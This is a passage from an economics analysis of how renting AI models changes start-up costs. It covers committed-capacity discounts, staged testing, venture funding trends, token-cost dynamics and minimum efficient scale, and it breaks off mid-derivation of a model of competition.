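The study compares running an open model with renting a closed one, but a start-up can also pay a hosting company by the token to run the open model. The start-up then gets the cheaper model without paying for a machine that sits idle. The host batches requests from many customers, and competition limits what it can charge. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies serving some models.

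Renting an open model from a host considerably weakens the case for buying hardware. In the study, the GPUs for Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open model, pay for themselves in 34 months when the alternative is paying for GPT-5. If a host offered Qwen3-235B at a tenth of GPT-5's price, the GPUs would take more than 35 years to pay for themselves.

Firms choose open models less often than one might expect from the prices. Open models accounted for less than 30 percent of the tokens that Demirer and colleagues observed on OpenRouter, perhaps because benchmarks don't measure some of what customers value in a closed model.

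Some firms have reasons other than cost to run a model themselves. A hospital, for example, may not allow patient records to leave its building. A start-up that has retrained an open model on its own data may have trouble finding a host that charges by the token, because no other customer wants that version. If the host has to reserve a machine for it, the start-up again pays for idle hours.

### How fixed costs return as a firm grows

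As a firm grows, some of its traffic eventually becomes predictable, which makes the discount on committed capacity more attractive. Suppose a block of capacity would cost a start-up $10,000 a month at the pay-by-use rate if it used the block all the time, and the supplier offers the block for a fixed $6,000 a month. Committing is cheaper only if the start-up will use more than 60 percent of the block. In general, with a fractional discount of d, the share of the block it expects to use must be above 1 − d.

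The firm can commit to some capacity at a discount and pay by the token for the rest. If its traffic varies between 4 million and 12 million tokens an hour, it can safely commit to the first 4 million, which it always uses. With a 40 percent discount, committing to more saves money as long as each added unit would be busy more than 60 percent of the time. As the firm grows, more of its traffic becomes predictable and more of its bill becomes fixed.

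Discounts for longer contracts can be large. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, used company disclosures to compare what buyers pay for a megawatt of AI computing, enough to run several hundred chips. The price was about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year on five-year contracts. Some of the gap may come from when the companies signed, since rents rose during 2026. The five-year buyers also included Microsoft and Nvidia, which can bargain harder than a start-up. Even at the lowest rate, a five-year contract commits the buyer to $48.5 million per megawatt, compared with about $20 million for six months at the short-term rate.

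The Information reported in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* that, according to brokers, some AI developers had rented more capacity than they could use. A start-up that commits to eight H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each owes $192,000. If it turns out to need only four and sublets the others at $2.20, it loses about $19,000, or $96,000 if nobody rents them.

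## Cheap tests and the option to stop

Most new ventures fail, so the timing of a payment can matter as much as its size. Founders usually can't recover what they spent before learning that nobody wanted their product. Renting an AI model lets them find out earlier whether anyone does, with more of their money unspent.

Suppose the founders' idea for checking tenancy agreements has a 10 percent chance of becoming a business worth $5 million and is otherwise worth nothing. Building the full product at once costs $600,000. The average payoff is $500,000, so they would lose $100,000 on average and should not start.

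Now suppose they first spend $60,000 on a version that runs on a rented model and offer it to landlords. If landlords buy, the founders spend another $540,000 on the full product. If not, they stop. A success still costs $600,000 in total. But if the test is always right, the average gain is

0.1 × ($5,000,000 − $540,000) − $60,000 = $386,000

That is $486,000 better than building at once, because in nine cases out of ten the founders never spend the $540,000. If the full product were free, they would gain only another $54,000 on average. Postponing the payment until after the test therefore gives them nine-tenths of the benefit of never having to make it.

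A real test can pass a bad idea if a few landlords buy out of curiosity and never return. If 20 percent of the bad ideas passed this way, 28 out of 100 such ventures would pass, 10 good and 18 bad, and the average gain would fall to about $289,000. A test can also reject a good idea, for example because the founders showed it to the wrong landlords.

| Arrangement | Chance of spending the $540,000 | Average spending | Average gain |
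|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 100% | $600,000 | −$100,000 |
| Perfect test | 10% | $114,000 | $386,000 |
| Test passes 20% of failures | 28% | $211,000 | $289,000 |
| Test passes 20% of failures and rejects 20% of successes | 26% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Test passes 80% of failures | 82% | $503,000 | −$3,000 |

Economists call the ability to stop after early results the option to abandon. With these odds, even a poor test gives that option some value. The venture stops being worthwhile only when the test passes about four-fifths of the ventures that would fail.

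### Why investors pay in stages

The same reasoning explains why venture capitalists invest in rounds. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) imagine a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $1 billion. Its average payoff is $10 million, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose investors can first run an experiment with a 10 percent chance of good news. Good news would raise the odds of success to 10 percent, and bad news would mean that success is impossible. After good news, investing the $11 million brings an average payoff of $100 million, a gain of $89 million. Since good news comes one time in ten, the experiment is worth up to $8.9 million, in addition to the $11 million invested if the news is good.

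If the test costs only $5.5 million, investors can afford to spend up to $45 million on the second stage. Saving $3.4 million on the test lets them spend an extra $34 million later, because they reach the second stage only one time in ten. Cheaper tests can therefore lead investors to fund more expensive companies.

Staging matters partly because investors struggle to pick winners at the start. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite records from a large and successful venture capital firm, whose partners scored each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the companies' eventual performance was 0.1, and nearly 60 percent of the investments lost money.

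Cheap tests also change which ideas are worth trying. The tenancy founders need at least a 12 percent chance of success to break even if they spend $600,000 upfront, but only about 1.3 percent if they can first run a perfect $60,000 test. Many of the ideas that become worth testing are therefore long shots, and most will fail. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf warn that a higher failure rate does not prove investors have become careless, since trying bolder ideas would also raise it. Their research with Michael Ewens on cloud computing found that investors became more willing to back unproven founders where Amazon's services had made starting cheaper.

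Funding a start-up in stages creates what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. The start-up can pass its test and still find that investors have no money for its sector. If the tenancy founders depend on investors for the $540,000 and there is a 30 percent chance that none will be available, their average gain with a perfect test falls from $386,000 to about $252,000. Investors can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but then they save less if they stop.

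Start-ups that raised money in 2022 may have suffered from this. A seed round is usually a start-up's first large investment from professional investors, and a Series A is the next. Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track their shareholders, analyzed its records in *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*. Of the start-ups that raised a seed round in early 2021, 32.7 percent had raised a Series A within two years, compared with only about 25 percent of the 2022 groups after three years. The records can't show how many of the rest had a bad product and how many had bad timing, and some may not have needed more money.

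### When a cheap test reveals little

Running a test that good and bad ideas pass equally often is worse than running none, because founders pay for it and learn nothing. After spending $60,000 on such a test, the tenancy founders would still have a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and pursuing it would cost another $540,000. That chance is worth $500,000 on average, so they should stop there, and they should not have run the test.

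For some products, founders can't tell whether to continue until they have done the expensive work. The company with software for reading heart scans can build a cheap prototype on a rented model, but it learns little until it has run a trial with patients. Suppose the odds and the total cost stay the same, but the founders learn nothing from the $60,000 prototype and the trial costs $400,000. They will then have spent $460,000 before they can make an informed decision to stop, and their average gain is $26,000 instead of $386,000.

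Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf write that cloud computing helped biotechnology and medical devices less than software. Physical products can still benefit from better computer simulation. A test reactor for a new nuclear design can cost $4 billion, but Bill Gates credited a revival of nuclear start-ups to advances in supercomputing, which let engineers examine a design before building it. Because investors' money is limited, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect capital to move towards software if tests get cheaper there and stay expensive in medicine, regardless of which society needs more. A medical start-up could then find it harder to raise money even though its own costs had not changed.

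Generative AI has made prototypes especially cheap, and founders can easily mistake a working prototype for evidence of demand. A demonstration in which the model finds a missing break clause shows that the product can work, but not that landlords will pay $10 for it. A free trial is only slightly better evidence, because people try free things they would never buy. If half of the ideas that will fail attract enough free users to pass the test, the average gain falls to $143,000. Founders can charge for the trial at almost no cost and learn much more, but they still have to get enough landlords to look at the offer.

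Rivals can run the same test. Suppose several teams have the same idea, each pays $60,000 to test it, and those who go ahead share the $5 million equally. On average, each team gains $136,000 if there are two teams and $11,000 if there are four, but loses $14,000 if there are five. Price cuts would make these results worse. A team that sells its test version in public also shows competitors whether customers want it, so they can skip the test and go straight to the second stage.

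The option to stop is also worth nothing to founders who won't stop. If they carry on after one failed test in five, they lose as much as they would from a test that wrongly passed 20 percent of failures. Some investors also avoid closing companies, according to Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, because they want a reputation for being friendly to founders. Such investors should prefer safer ideas, since they gain less from an early warning. A small monthly bill for tokens makes stopping harder in one respect, because founders feel little pressure to give up. Their largest loss from continuing may be another year of their own time.

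### Who was short of capital?

Lower startup costs produce more firms only if those costs were stopping people from starting them. Economists have disagreed for a century about whether a lack of capital holds entrepreneurs back. Frank Knight argued in 1921 that entrepreneurs have to bear most of the risk themselves because outsiders supply too little capital. Joseph Schumpeter thought that a person with a good idea could generally find a capitalist to take the risk.

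Evans and Jovanovic (1989), in *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints*, set out to measure who was right. In their model, a person with assets of z can put at most λz into a business:

k ≤ λz

Here k is the capital invested. Founders can invest only their own savings if λ is 1, and can borrow whatever they need if it is infinite. Evans and Jovanovic estimated λ from a survey of 1,443 white American men in their twenties and early thirties who had jobs in 1976, of whom 59 were self-employed by 1978. Their preferred estimate was 1.44. A man with typical savings of $7,433 could therefore invest about $10,700.

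They calculated that removing the limit would have raised the share of men who became self-employed over the two years from 3.81 to 5.11 percent. Lack of capital therefore kept out 1.3 percent of the group, or about one potential entrepreneur for every three who started. Most of the men could have financed a business of the right size for them, since even a man of well above average ability needed only about $8,600. The men held back had high ability but low savings. Many were also badly paid, which gave them more reason than most to leave their jobs.

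Evans and Jovanovic call the estimates "merely suggestive", and the sample included only 59 entrants. A version of the model that allowed ability to vary with wealth implied that removing the borrowing limit would increase entry sixfold, which they considered implausible.

Hurst and Lusardi (2004) reached a different conclusion in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*. Using a long-running survey of American households, they found that the chance of starting a business hardly changed with wealth below about the 95th percentile and rose only above it. Wealth mattered no more in industries where starting was expensive than in others, which is hard to explain if lack of capital was the main obstacle. Households in regions where house prices had risen strongly were also no more likely to start a business, even though owners there had more to borrow against.

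The two results conflict less than they seem to. The wealthiest people can account for most of an average effect of wealth, and Evans and Jovanovic studied young men, who had had little time to save. They also excluded anyone who was unemployed in 1976, though they noted evidence that unemployed workers were about twice as likely as others to become self-employed. Because people without jobs tend to have less wealth, a survey that includes them could show no overall relationship between wealth and self-employment even if lack of savings held back people in steady work.

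Borrowing offers another way to reconcile them. In *On the Relationship between Household Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, Lee (2017) noted that a substantial number of people who start businesses owe more than they own, which would be impossible in the 1989 model. When Lee added personal credit to that model, the link between wealth and entry disappeared, but new owners still invested too little, which caused a large economic loss. A lack of capital seems to limit what a new firm can do more than whether someone starts it.

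If so, AI-as-a-service may mainly help ordinary founders equip their firms better, rather than lead them to start firms that would not otherwise exist. Only 3 percent of the founders Gusto asked said they would probably not have started without AI, which is consistent with this, though their answers are weak evidence.

Some ventures once needed $600,000 before their first sale, and few people can raise that much from savings and credit cards. Venture capital was not a realistic alternative for most of them. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf put the number of US start-ups that received a first round at about 1,000 a year, out of 500,000. The founder with the most to gain from lower upfront costs is therefore someone with a good idea for a software product, modest savings and no connections to investors. None of these studies shows how many such people there are, because most of the businesses in them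 needed far less money.

### How much new ventures raise

In 2026 the typical start-up's first funding round shrank slightly on one measure, but the next round grew. One might expect both to shrink if starting a company has become so much cheaper.

| Median US round | Seed | Series A |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook-NVCA, 2025 | $3.5 million | $14.0 million |
| PitchBook-NVCA, first half of 2026 | $3.0 million | $19.4 million |
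| Walker, software companies on Carta, six months to July 2026 | $4.1 million | $14.4 million |

The first two rows come from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly review by a data company and the US venture capital association. The third comes from Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*. It covers only software companies that use Carta and excludes rounds that extend an earlier one. On either measure, a seed round is at least fifty times the $60,000 test. Three million dollars would cover the payroll of the average start-up in Gupta and colleagues' data for about two years.

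According to Crunchbase figures summarised by Pipeline Road (2026), rounds of $10 million or more rose from 2 percent of US seed deals in 2018 to 9 percent in 2025. US start-ups raised $19.4 billion in seed money that year, but $2 billion of it went to one company, Thinking Machines Lab, so totals like this are a poor guide to the typical founder.

The same problem affects the headline figures for all venture capital. PitchBook-NVCA counted $412.7 billion of US investment in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, but 87.5 percent of it went into rounds of $100 million or more. Smaller rounds came to $51.4 billion. At that pace, they would total about $103 billion for the year, slightly less than the roughly $106 billion they raised in 2025, so the amount invested outside the largest deals was not booming.

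It is less clear whether more start-ups are getting money. PitchBook-NVCA estimated that 5,674 companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, a pace that would set a record of more than 10,000 for the year. But Walker found fewer seed and Series A rounds on Carta than before, at higher valuations. Chittum (2026), in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*, reports that US start-ups raised $42 billion in Series A rounds in the first ten months of the year, 60 percent more than a year earlier, while the number of deals stayed close to its recent average of 1,200 a year. These counts could all be right if many more companies are getting a small first investment but no more than before are reaching the second.

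### Why cheaper starts and larger rounds go together

Some of the companies that cost the least to start never appear in funding data. Founders who can test an idea for a few thousand dollars may pay for the test themselves, and if customers start paying, they may never look for investors. The companies that do raise money are then increasingly those with expensive plans, so the median funding round can grow even while the cost of starting a company falls.

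Founders who want investors can now run the test before asking for money. Roseanne Wincek, a venture capitalist, told Chittum that $1 million of annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of a company's subscriptions) used to be enough for a Series A, but that a start-up now probably needs that much to raise a decent seed round. Investors can ask for more evidence partly because it has become cheaper to produce.

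An investor who waits until a venture has passed a test also pays more, because the venture is then more likely to succeed. Before its test, the tenancy venture has a 10 percent chance of $5 million, which is worth $500,000 before subtracting any further spending. If it passes the test that lets through 20 percent of failures, its chance of success rises to 10 in 28, or 36 percent, and its value on the same basis rises to $1.8 million.

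A higher valuation leads to a larger round even if the company's needs have not changed. The money a start-up raises is the share it sells multiplied by its valuation, and that share changes slowly. In Walker's *2025 Seed Fundraising Market AI and Semiconductors Lead*, many start-ups sold about 20 percent of the company in their seed round. By July 2026 the median had fallen to 18 percent, at a median valuation of $24.3 million. Selling 18 percent of a company raises about $2.2 million at a $12 million valuation and about $4.4 million at $24.3 million. Some founders sell less, but investors usually want a stake large enough to matter if the company succeeds.

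Investors' own budgets have the same effect. Wincek told Chittum that large funds now join early rounds, and that to them a $50 million cheque is little different from a $10 million one. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, which tracks the deals of leading venture firms worldwide, found that their median seed deal in 2025 was 3.3 times the size of the market's. Valuations also depend on fashion. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reported that more than 60 percent of the money its customers raised in the first quarter went to AI companies.

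Start-ups also have plenty to spend the money on once a test succeeds. Competitors can build the same product just as cheaply, so a company may try to get ahead by hiring better engineers or signing up customers first. Wincek said money doesn't go as far as it did, partly because talent in San Francisco is expensive and computing costs are rising. This fits the arithmetic of Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in which a cheaper first stage makes a more expensive second stage affordable. PitchBook-NVCA's data fit it too, since the median seed round fell while the median Series A rose. However, a rush of investors into AI could have produced the same pattern, so this isn't proof.

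Some of the largest early funding rounds have little to do with cheap tests. Chittum reported that the AI research lab Mirendil raised $1 billion in a Series A in November 2026, and that the AI infrastructure company TypeSafe AI had raised $870 million the month before. Wincek described founders with outstanding records who raise very large sums "with a deck and nothing else". Their investors are paying for scarce researchers and computing before seeing a product, much as the tenancy founders would if they spent all $600,000 at once.

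## Margins and risk when costs rise with use

A founder who rents a model risks less before launch but keeps less of each sale afterwards. In the tenancy example, the renters keep $6 of every $10 (a 60 percent gross margin) and the builders keep $9 (90 percent). A fall in sales hurts the builders more, but if the supplier raises its price per check, that hurts only the renters.

### Operating leverage

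Operating leverage measures how strongly profit responds to a change in sales:

operating leverage = contribution / operating profit

Contribution is revenue minus variable costs. Operating profit is contribution minus fixed costs. Suppose each venture sells 100,000 checks and deducts its whole upfront cost from the revenue.

| | Builders | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
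| Variable costs | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Contribution | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Fixed costs | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Operating profit | $300,000 | $540,000 |
| Operating leverage | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Profit if sales fall 10% | $210,000 (−30%) | $480,000 (−11%) |
| Profit if the renters' cost per check rises from $4 to $6 | $300,000 (unchanged) | $340,000 (−37%) |

A ratio of 3.0 means that a 1 percent change in sales changes profit by 3 percent, in either direction. The ratio is highest just above the break-even point. At 70,000 checks the builders' profit is only $30,000 and their ratio is 21, so losing 5 percent of their sales would wipe out the profit. At 200,000 checks their ratio is 1.5. The renters' ratio stays between 1.0 and 1.2 over the same range.

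The renters are vulnerable to changes in the cost of each check. An increase of $2 per check reduces their profit by $200,000, more than three times what they lose when sales fall by a tenth. They still earn more than the builders at this volume, but building becomes cheaper at 108,000 checks instead of 180,000. If the cost fell to $2 per check, building would not become cheaper until 540,000 checks. A venture that chose correctly at launch may therefore need to reconsider a year later.

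The builders' $600,000 is mostly sunk, so they keep collecting $9 a check even if sales fall short. The renters would lose money on every sale if their cost per check passed $10. Owning servers protects the builders from increases in the supplier's price, but if each agreement starts to need more computing, their servers fill up sooner and they have to buy more.

### How bills rise while tokens get cheaper

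The price of AI has fallen so fast that a venture that rents AI might expect to keep its margin without effort. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarised Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

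The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The detailed measurements cover three years, and Roodman and Bye rely on coarser evidence for the two years before that. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A multiple-choice question is much easier to price than a tenancy report that someone has to review and perhaps rerun.

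Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's ability, the best available in 2023, had fallen roughly a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed flat through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, as customers moved to better models. The model behind the median token scored 0.30 on a composite index of ability in January and 0.44 in December. Most customers also passed up the 90 percent discount on open models of similar ability. The average price leaves out caching discounts, so real payments may have fallen somewhat.

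Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that, between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model available on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold. If token prices fall tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, the best answer costs ten times as much as before. A venture can keep the saving if its customers are happy with last year's quality, but probably not if they compare it with the newest rival.

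Better models can use more computing by reasoning for longer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that in tests of models with reasoning switched on, hidden reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of spending on generated tokens. The start-up that drafts email replies for online shops pays 5 cents, without caching, for a reply that uses 500 output tokens. If 400 of those tokens are reasoning and a new model uses 4,000 reasoning tokens instead, the reply costs 12.2 cents at the same price per token, and the shop may notice no difference.

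Agents also add to the bill because they work through a task in many steps, usually sending the model everything that has happened so far at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a ten-step job sends 110,000 input tokens in total and a twenty-step job sends 420,000, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input. Caching makes the repeated part cheaper, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input still dominated the cost of coding agents with caching turned on.

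In one study, eight models each ran four times on 500 real software problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy levelled off in the costlier runs, where agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved. They were also poor at predicting their own token use and consistently guessed too low, so a venture can't rely on an agent's estimate of what a task will cost.

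A customer who pays by the token pays for failed attempts too. Suppose $3 of the renters' $4 cost per check is the supplier's charge for one attempt to check an agreement. If only 60 percent of attempts produce a usable report, the average charge per usable report is $3 / 0.6, or $5, and the cost of a check rises from $4 to $6. That would cut their profit by 37 percent, even if no prices changed. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey by an investment firm, describes a worse case, in which a company budgeted ten cents a run for an automated workflow but the cost passed $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected themselves.

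Flat subscriptions add the risk of heavy users. Suppose the founders offer letting agents unlimited checks for $100 a month, and 100 sign up. If each runs ten checks a month, serving them costs $4,000 and the gross margin is 60 percent. If five of them run 200 checks each while the rest still run ten, the cost rises to $7,800 and the margin falls to 22 percent. An unlimited plan also appeals most to the people who will use it most. AI suppliers have the same problem, and Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* described their low-cost subscriptions as among their most heavily subsidised products.

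The effect of cheaper tokens on how much people use them is less certain. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run price elasticity of about −1.1, which means that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent would sell about 12 percent more tokens and take in about 1 percent more money. But they measured how customers choose between hosts of the same open model, so much of the extra demand comes from rival hosts. The response across the whole market should be smaller, and a general price cut would probably reduce total spending in the short run.

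Over a longer period, spending has risen. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450 percent, which implies a bill 2.75 times as large. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, called this an example of Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. This growth is compatible with the elasticity finding, because the elasticity describes how customers react to a price change within days, whereas a year's growth in use also reflects better models, new products and new customers.

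Bills do not have to keep rising, either. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, in Ramp's records, the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by early September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the fall partly to price cuts and partly to customers switching to simpler models. The most advanced models' share of use dropped from about 53 to 45 percent in roughly a month. The average therefore stayed flat in 2025 because of the models customers chose, and many customers chose different ones in 2026.

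### Selling AI output and using AI internally

All of this matters most to ventures that resell a model's output, as the tenancy and email start-ups do. Their bill rises with every customer, and accountants count it as a direct cost, which reduces gross margin. If an architect's practice uses AI to draft planning statements, its bill depends instead on how many employees use the model and how much, and another client adds little to it. That spending is an overhead, closer to a fixed cost than a variable one.

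ICONIQ surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies building AI products. Gross margins averaged 45 percent in 2025, and the executives projected 53 percent for 2026. Spending on AI for the companies' own staff was 11 percent of revenue in 2025, and they expected it to reach 16 percent in 2026. If both sets of figures apply to the same revenue, a company with $100 of sales had $34 left after the cost of sales and internal AI in 2025, and expects $37 in 2026. Internal AI would take up five of the eight points gained in gross margin, though some of that spending may replace salaries or other software.

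ICONIQ invests in companies of this kind, and its report draws on some companies in its own portfolio. The 2026 figures are forecasts by executives who have reason to be hopeful. Most importantly, the sample consists of software companies with AI products, so it provides little evidence about new firms in general. Most new firms sell something else and use AI, if at all, through a few subscriptions.

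Internal spending can still become large. Rogelberg reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. At that rate, the average start-up in Gupta and colleagues' data, which has 11 employees, would spend $198,000 a year on AI, or 29 percent of its sales. The 1 percent of firms on Ramp that spend the most on AI spend about $7,200 per employee a month. At one early-stage company in ICONIQ's report, the top engineers use up to $8,000 of tokens a day.

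Heavy internal use also raises operating leverage. If the renters spent $100,000 on coding agents in the year they sold 100,000 checks, their profit would be $440,000 and their ratio 1.4 instead of 1.1. They could cut that spending without turning customers away, unlike the $3 they pay for each check. One supplier often sends a single bill for both, so founders need to separate the two to tell whether a rise comes from more sales or from their own engineers' use.

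### What it costs to control the bill

Routing, which means sending easy work to a cheaper model, usually offers the largest saving. Suppose a small model can handle the 80 percent of tenancy agreements that follow a standard form, at 40 cents each instead of $3. The average supplier charge falls to 92 cents, which adds $208,000 to profit on 100,000 checks. But the founders have to pay upfront to build the router and test both models, which turns part of a variable cost back into a fixed one. If that work costs $50,000, it pays for itself after about 24,000 checks.

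Routing may also reduce quality. If the small model makes serious mistakes in an extra 2 percent of the agreements it handles, that is 1,600 faulty reports. Refunds and claims averaging $130 per faulty report would cancel the $208,000 saving. Routing suits email drafts, which the shop reads before sending, better than legal checks that a landlord relies on. However, buyers of legal work on OpenRouter seem less cautious. Demirer and colleagues found that they paid an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens in late 2025, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation.

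Founders can't tell from a price list which model will cost less to use. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites 336 comparisons of models on particular tasks. In about a third of them, the model with the lower listed price cost more, mainly because some low-priced models reason at great length. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a router for AI agents, therefore ranks models by their cost per request in trials. A venture has to repeat such trials on its own work whenever it considers a new model.

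Perhaps for this reason, routing was slow to spread. Among companies buying models through Microsoft's cloud in mid-2025, Demirer and colleagues found that about half used only one in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90 percent of their work to a single model. The companies in ICONIQ's later survey used an average of 3.3 models, but their business is building AI products, so they have more to gain from routing.

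Caching is cheaper to set up, but it works only while the start of each prompt stays the same, so the email start-up has less freedom to tailor its instructions to each shop or change them during the day. Cutting the prompt is riskier. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens an agent received from its tools raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again. Lowering a model's reasoning effort can be safer. *The Reasoning Tax* found that higher settings often improved accuracy only slightly, and that long reasoning is wasteful for tasks such as sorting or formatting.

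A usage cap limits how much a heavy user can cost. If the founders allow each letting agent 25 checks a month, the number that the $100 fee covers, their margin rises from 22 to 57 percent even if all five heavy users stay. But those five found the product most useful, and they may leave for a rival or complain to other agents. The founders could instead charge $5 for each check above 25. An agent who ran 200 would then pay $975, and the founders would earn $175 from her instead of losing $700. Inside a firm, a cap loses no sales but can stop an engineer halfway through a useful job. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff, which is less restrictive than a cap.

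Charging customers by use passes the variable cost on to them. If the renters' cost rises to $6 and they raise their price from $10 to $12, they still earn $6 a check. This earns them more than absorbing the increase would, as long as they keep more than two-thirds of their customers. But their revenue becomes harder to predict, and customers who pay for each use may use the product less. Customers also expect to pay less when token prices fall. In ICONIQ's survey, the share of companies charging by consumption rose from 35 to 42 percent in six months, though subscriptions were still more common and many companies combined the two.

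Charging only for a successful result makes a service easier to sell, because the customer never pays for a failure. The share of companies doing so rose from 18 to 23 percent over the same six months. But a venture that charges this way bears the whole cost of retries. The tenancy founders, for example, charge $10 for a finished report but pay for every attempt by the token. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. If suppliers sold on those terms, they would bear the cost of the 40 percent of attempts that fail, and the founders could set their price without guessing how many retries the model will need.

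## Minimum efficient scale and barriers to entry

Ventures that rent a model have thinner margins than ventures that build one, which matters most when the two compete. Whether a newcomer can compete depends partly on the minimum efficient scale, which is how much a firm has to sell before its average cost is close to the lowest possible.

### The smallest efficient firm

As output (q) grows, the fixed cost (F) matters less and less, and average cost, F/q + c, gets ever closer to the variable cost of a unit (c) without reaching it. Strictly speaking, no firm is ever large enough, so economists choose a margin. If "efficient" means within 10 percent of the lowest average cost, a firm needs

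F/q + c ≤ 1.1c

which rearranges to

q ≥ 10F/c

The founders who build the tenancy checker have a fixed cost of $600,000 and a variable cost of $1 per check, so their minimum efficient scale is 6 million checks. Those who rent the AI have a fixed cost of $60,000 and a variable cost of $4 per check, so their minimum efficient scale is 150,000 checks. If landlords will buy 6 million checks over the product's life, the market has room for one venture of efficient size that builds or forty that rent.

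Only part of that fortyfold difference is an improvement. A factor of ten comes from the lower fixed cost, and the other factor of four comes from the higher variable cost, because 10 percent of $4 is four times 10 percent of $1. By this measure, a firm can lower its minimum efficient scale just by spending more on each unit. If the renters' cost fell from $4 to $2 a check, their minimum efficient scale would double to 300,000, even though they would be better off at every volume.

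### Where a large rival is cheaper

Average cost itself is a better guide to who can undercut whom.

| Checks sold | Builders' average cost | Renters' average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $61.00 | $10.00 |
| 150,000 | $5.00 | $4.40 |
| 180,000 | $4.33 | $4.33 |
| 200,000 | $4.00 | $4.30 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.60 | $4.06 |
| 6,000,000 | $1.10 | $4.01 |

The builders have lower costs than the renters above 180,000 checks, and above 200,000 their average cost is lower than the renters can reach at any volume. A builder that sells a million checks at $3.50 each makes a $1.9 million profit, while a renter that matches that price loses at least 50 cents on every check.

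The builder may not want to cut its price that far for everyone just to drive out one small renter, since the same million sales at $10 a check would bring a profit of $8.4 million. It could instead offer discounts only to the landlords the renter approaches. The threat is believable because most of the builder's $600,000 is sunk, and any further sale above $1 adds to its profit. The renters have little to lose by leaving, which makes it safer for them to enter but also easier for a rival to push them out.

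Ventures that rent AI can also build their own system later. At $10 a check, they will have made $840,000 after costs once they have sold 150,000 checks, which is enough to pay for it. But a large rival has the most reason to cut its price just before they reach that point.

A renter is safe from undercutting only if the supplier's scale makes renting about as cheap as owning. The supplier's charge accounts for $3 of the renters' $4 cost per check. An index of language-model prices compiled by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. If the supplier's charge fell by that much, to 60 cents, building would not become cheaper than renting until 900,000 checks. With the 90 percent discount that Demirer and colleagues found on open models, the figure would be 1.8 million. However, the charge per check will fall by less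 than model prices if each check needs more tokens. It also depends on competition among suppliers, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) describes their market as highly oligopolistic.

A large rival will probably rent the same model as the newcomer and negotiate a volume discount rather than train a model from scratch. The discount gives it a smaller cost advantage than building a model would, but it doesn't have to risk $600,000.

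### How many firms a market can hold

Minimum efficient scale takes no account of what competition does to the price. A standard model of competition in quantities does. Suppose the price depends on the total number of units, Q, that all the firms put on the market:

price = a − bQ

Here a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how far the price falls with each extra unit. Each of N equal firms chooses its output, taking the output of the others as given. The result is

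output of each firm = (a − c) / (b(N + 1))

price − c = (a − c) / (N + 1)

Multiplying the two gives what each firm earns before its fixed cost:

(a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²)

New firms enter as long as this is more than F. Setting the two equal gives the number of firms at which entry stops:

N = (a − c) / √(bF) − 1

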